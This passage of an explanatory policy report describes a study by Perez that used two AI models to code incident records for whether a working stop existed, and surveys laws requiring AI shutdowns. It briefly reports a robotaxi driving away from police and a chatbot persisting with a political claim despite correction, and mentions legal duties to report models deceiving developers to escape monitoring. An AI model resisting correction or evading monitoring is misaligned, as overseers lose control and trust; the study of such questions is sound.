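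If these results are right, giving a regulator the authority to halt biased scoring software would fill a gap, but the same authority over a car or robot would achieve little unless the law also required the manufacturer to build a working stop. The evidence on software agents is thin, because they account for only 6 of the 30 agents that lacked technical means. Most of the rest were vehicles and robots.

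The overall 80% figure also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, because what was mainly missing was a duty to remove them. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 cases as technical gaps instead, on the ground that no filter reliably catches fakes before they spread, would lower the legal share from 80% to about 41%.

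Laws have begun to fill this gap. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove sexual images within 48 hours of a valid request if the person shown didn't consent to their publication. The Act doesn't affect the software that made the images, but on December 2, 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems for making such images.

### How far to trust the count

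Claude and Codex agreed in 91% of cases on whether an incident belonged in the study, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop had been possible. These figures are inflated because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three kappas were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. A kappa of 0.46 with 80% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement.

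The models' answers differed most over whether a stop was "available but not used" or "possible but absent", with this split occurring on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. A company can nearly always switch off its own software. If it had no duty to do so, one coder may reasonably answer that a stop was available, and another that nobody had the authority to require one. Where no other rule settled the answer, Perez chose "available", which worked against his argument that authority was missing.

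The models could also agree and still be wrong. Perez deliberately chose 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, rechecked them, and changed 5. But the finding that most incidents had no stop is fairly robust. Of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically in every respect, 83% had no stop. When Perez resolved disputed cases the other way, the share for the whole collection rose to about 86%.

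A bigger limitation is that the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. If operators had also halted 4,000 systems so early that nobody reported them, the true share without a stop would be about 19%. The 80% therefore describes publicly reported harms and doesn't measure how often stops fail when people try to use them.

Stops were more common among agents (32%) than among assistive systems (23%) or other software (18%). This may be because regulators are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. The models were also least reliable at judging how autonomous a system was. Only two incidents involved a system that appeared to resist being stopped. In one, a Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political claim into unrelated answers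 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something.

| Law | What leads to a stop | Who acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reason to suspect a risk | The deployer | Its own use of the system |
| South Korea's informatization law | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central government agency makes a request, which the company must obey without good cause to refuse | The system |
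| Vietnam's AI law | A serious incident | The developer and provider, or a state agency | The system |
| South Korea's AI law | A breach found by investigators | The science minister | The company's supply of the system |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content, or refusal to correct violations | The provider or regulators | The content or the service |
| China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots | A major security threat, or refusal to correct violations | The provider or regulators | The service |
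| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee's changes prevent the system from labelling its output as AI-made | The provider, within 96 hours | One customer's use |

Only the first three target a running system. South Korea's informatization law comes closest to an official emergency stop, but it gives the power to every central agency, so in a crisis several might make requests or each might wait for another. None of the seven fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

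Laws require a way to stop AI more often than the figure of seven out of forty suggests, because the forty include thirteen very similar American laws on companion chatbots, as well as company policies and voluntary standards that couldn't bind anyone. If one counts only national, regional and state laws and treats the thirteen chatbot laws as one, seven out of fourteen require some kind of stop. Perez also left out laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, so the count omits California's power to restrict driverless taxis immediately, which is more specific than most of the seven.

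The chatbot laws require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the chatbot to end a conversation. The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that failed, would have applied when a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the messages and decided what to do. The user might have waited hours for a reply, and the company's own staff or agents would have made the decision.

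California and New York also require developers to report serious safety incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority that receives a report any power to stop the model.

The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe when each company would delay developing or releasing a model, but they contain no procedure for halting one that customers already use.

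Since any stop may come too late, Perez proposes that laws also limit what an agent can make irreversible. Certain actions would take final effect only after a waiting period following the agent's instruction. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and an email service would keep deleted messages recoverable. But a hospital's agent ordering urgently needed blood can't wait a day, so he would require the delay only where the action's possible harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.
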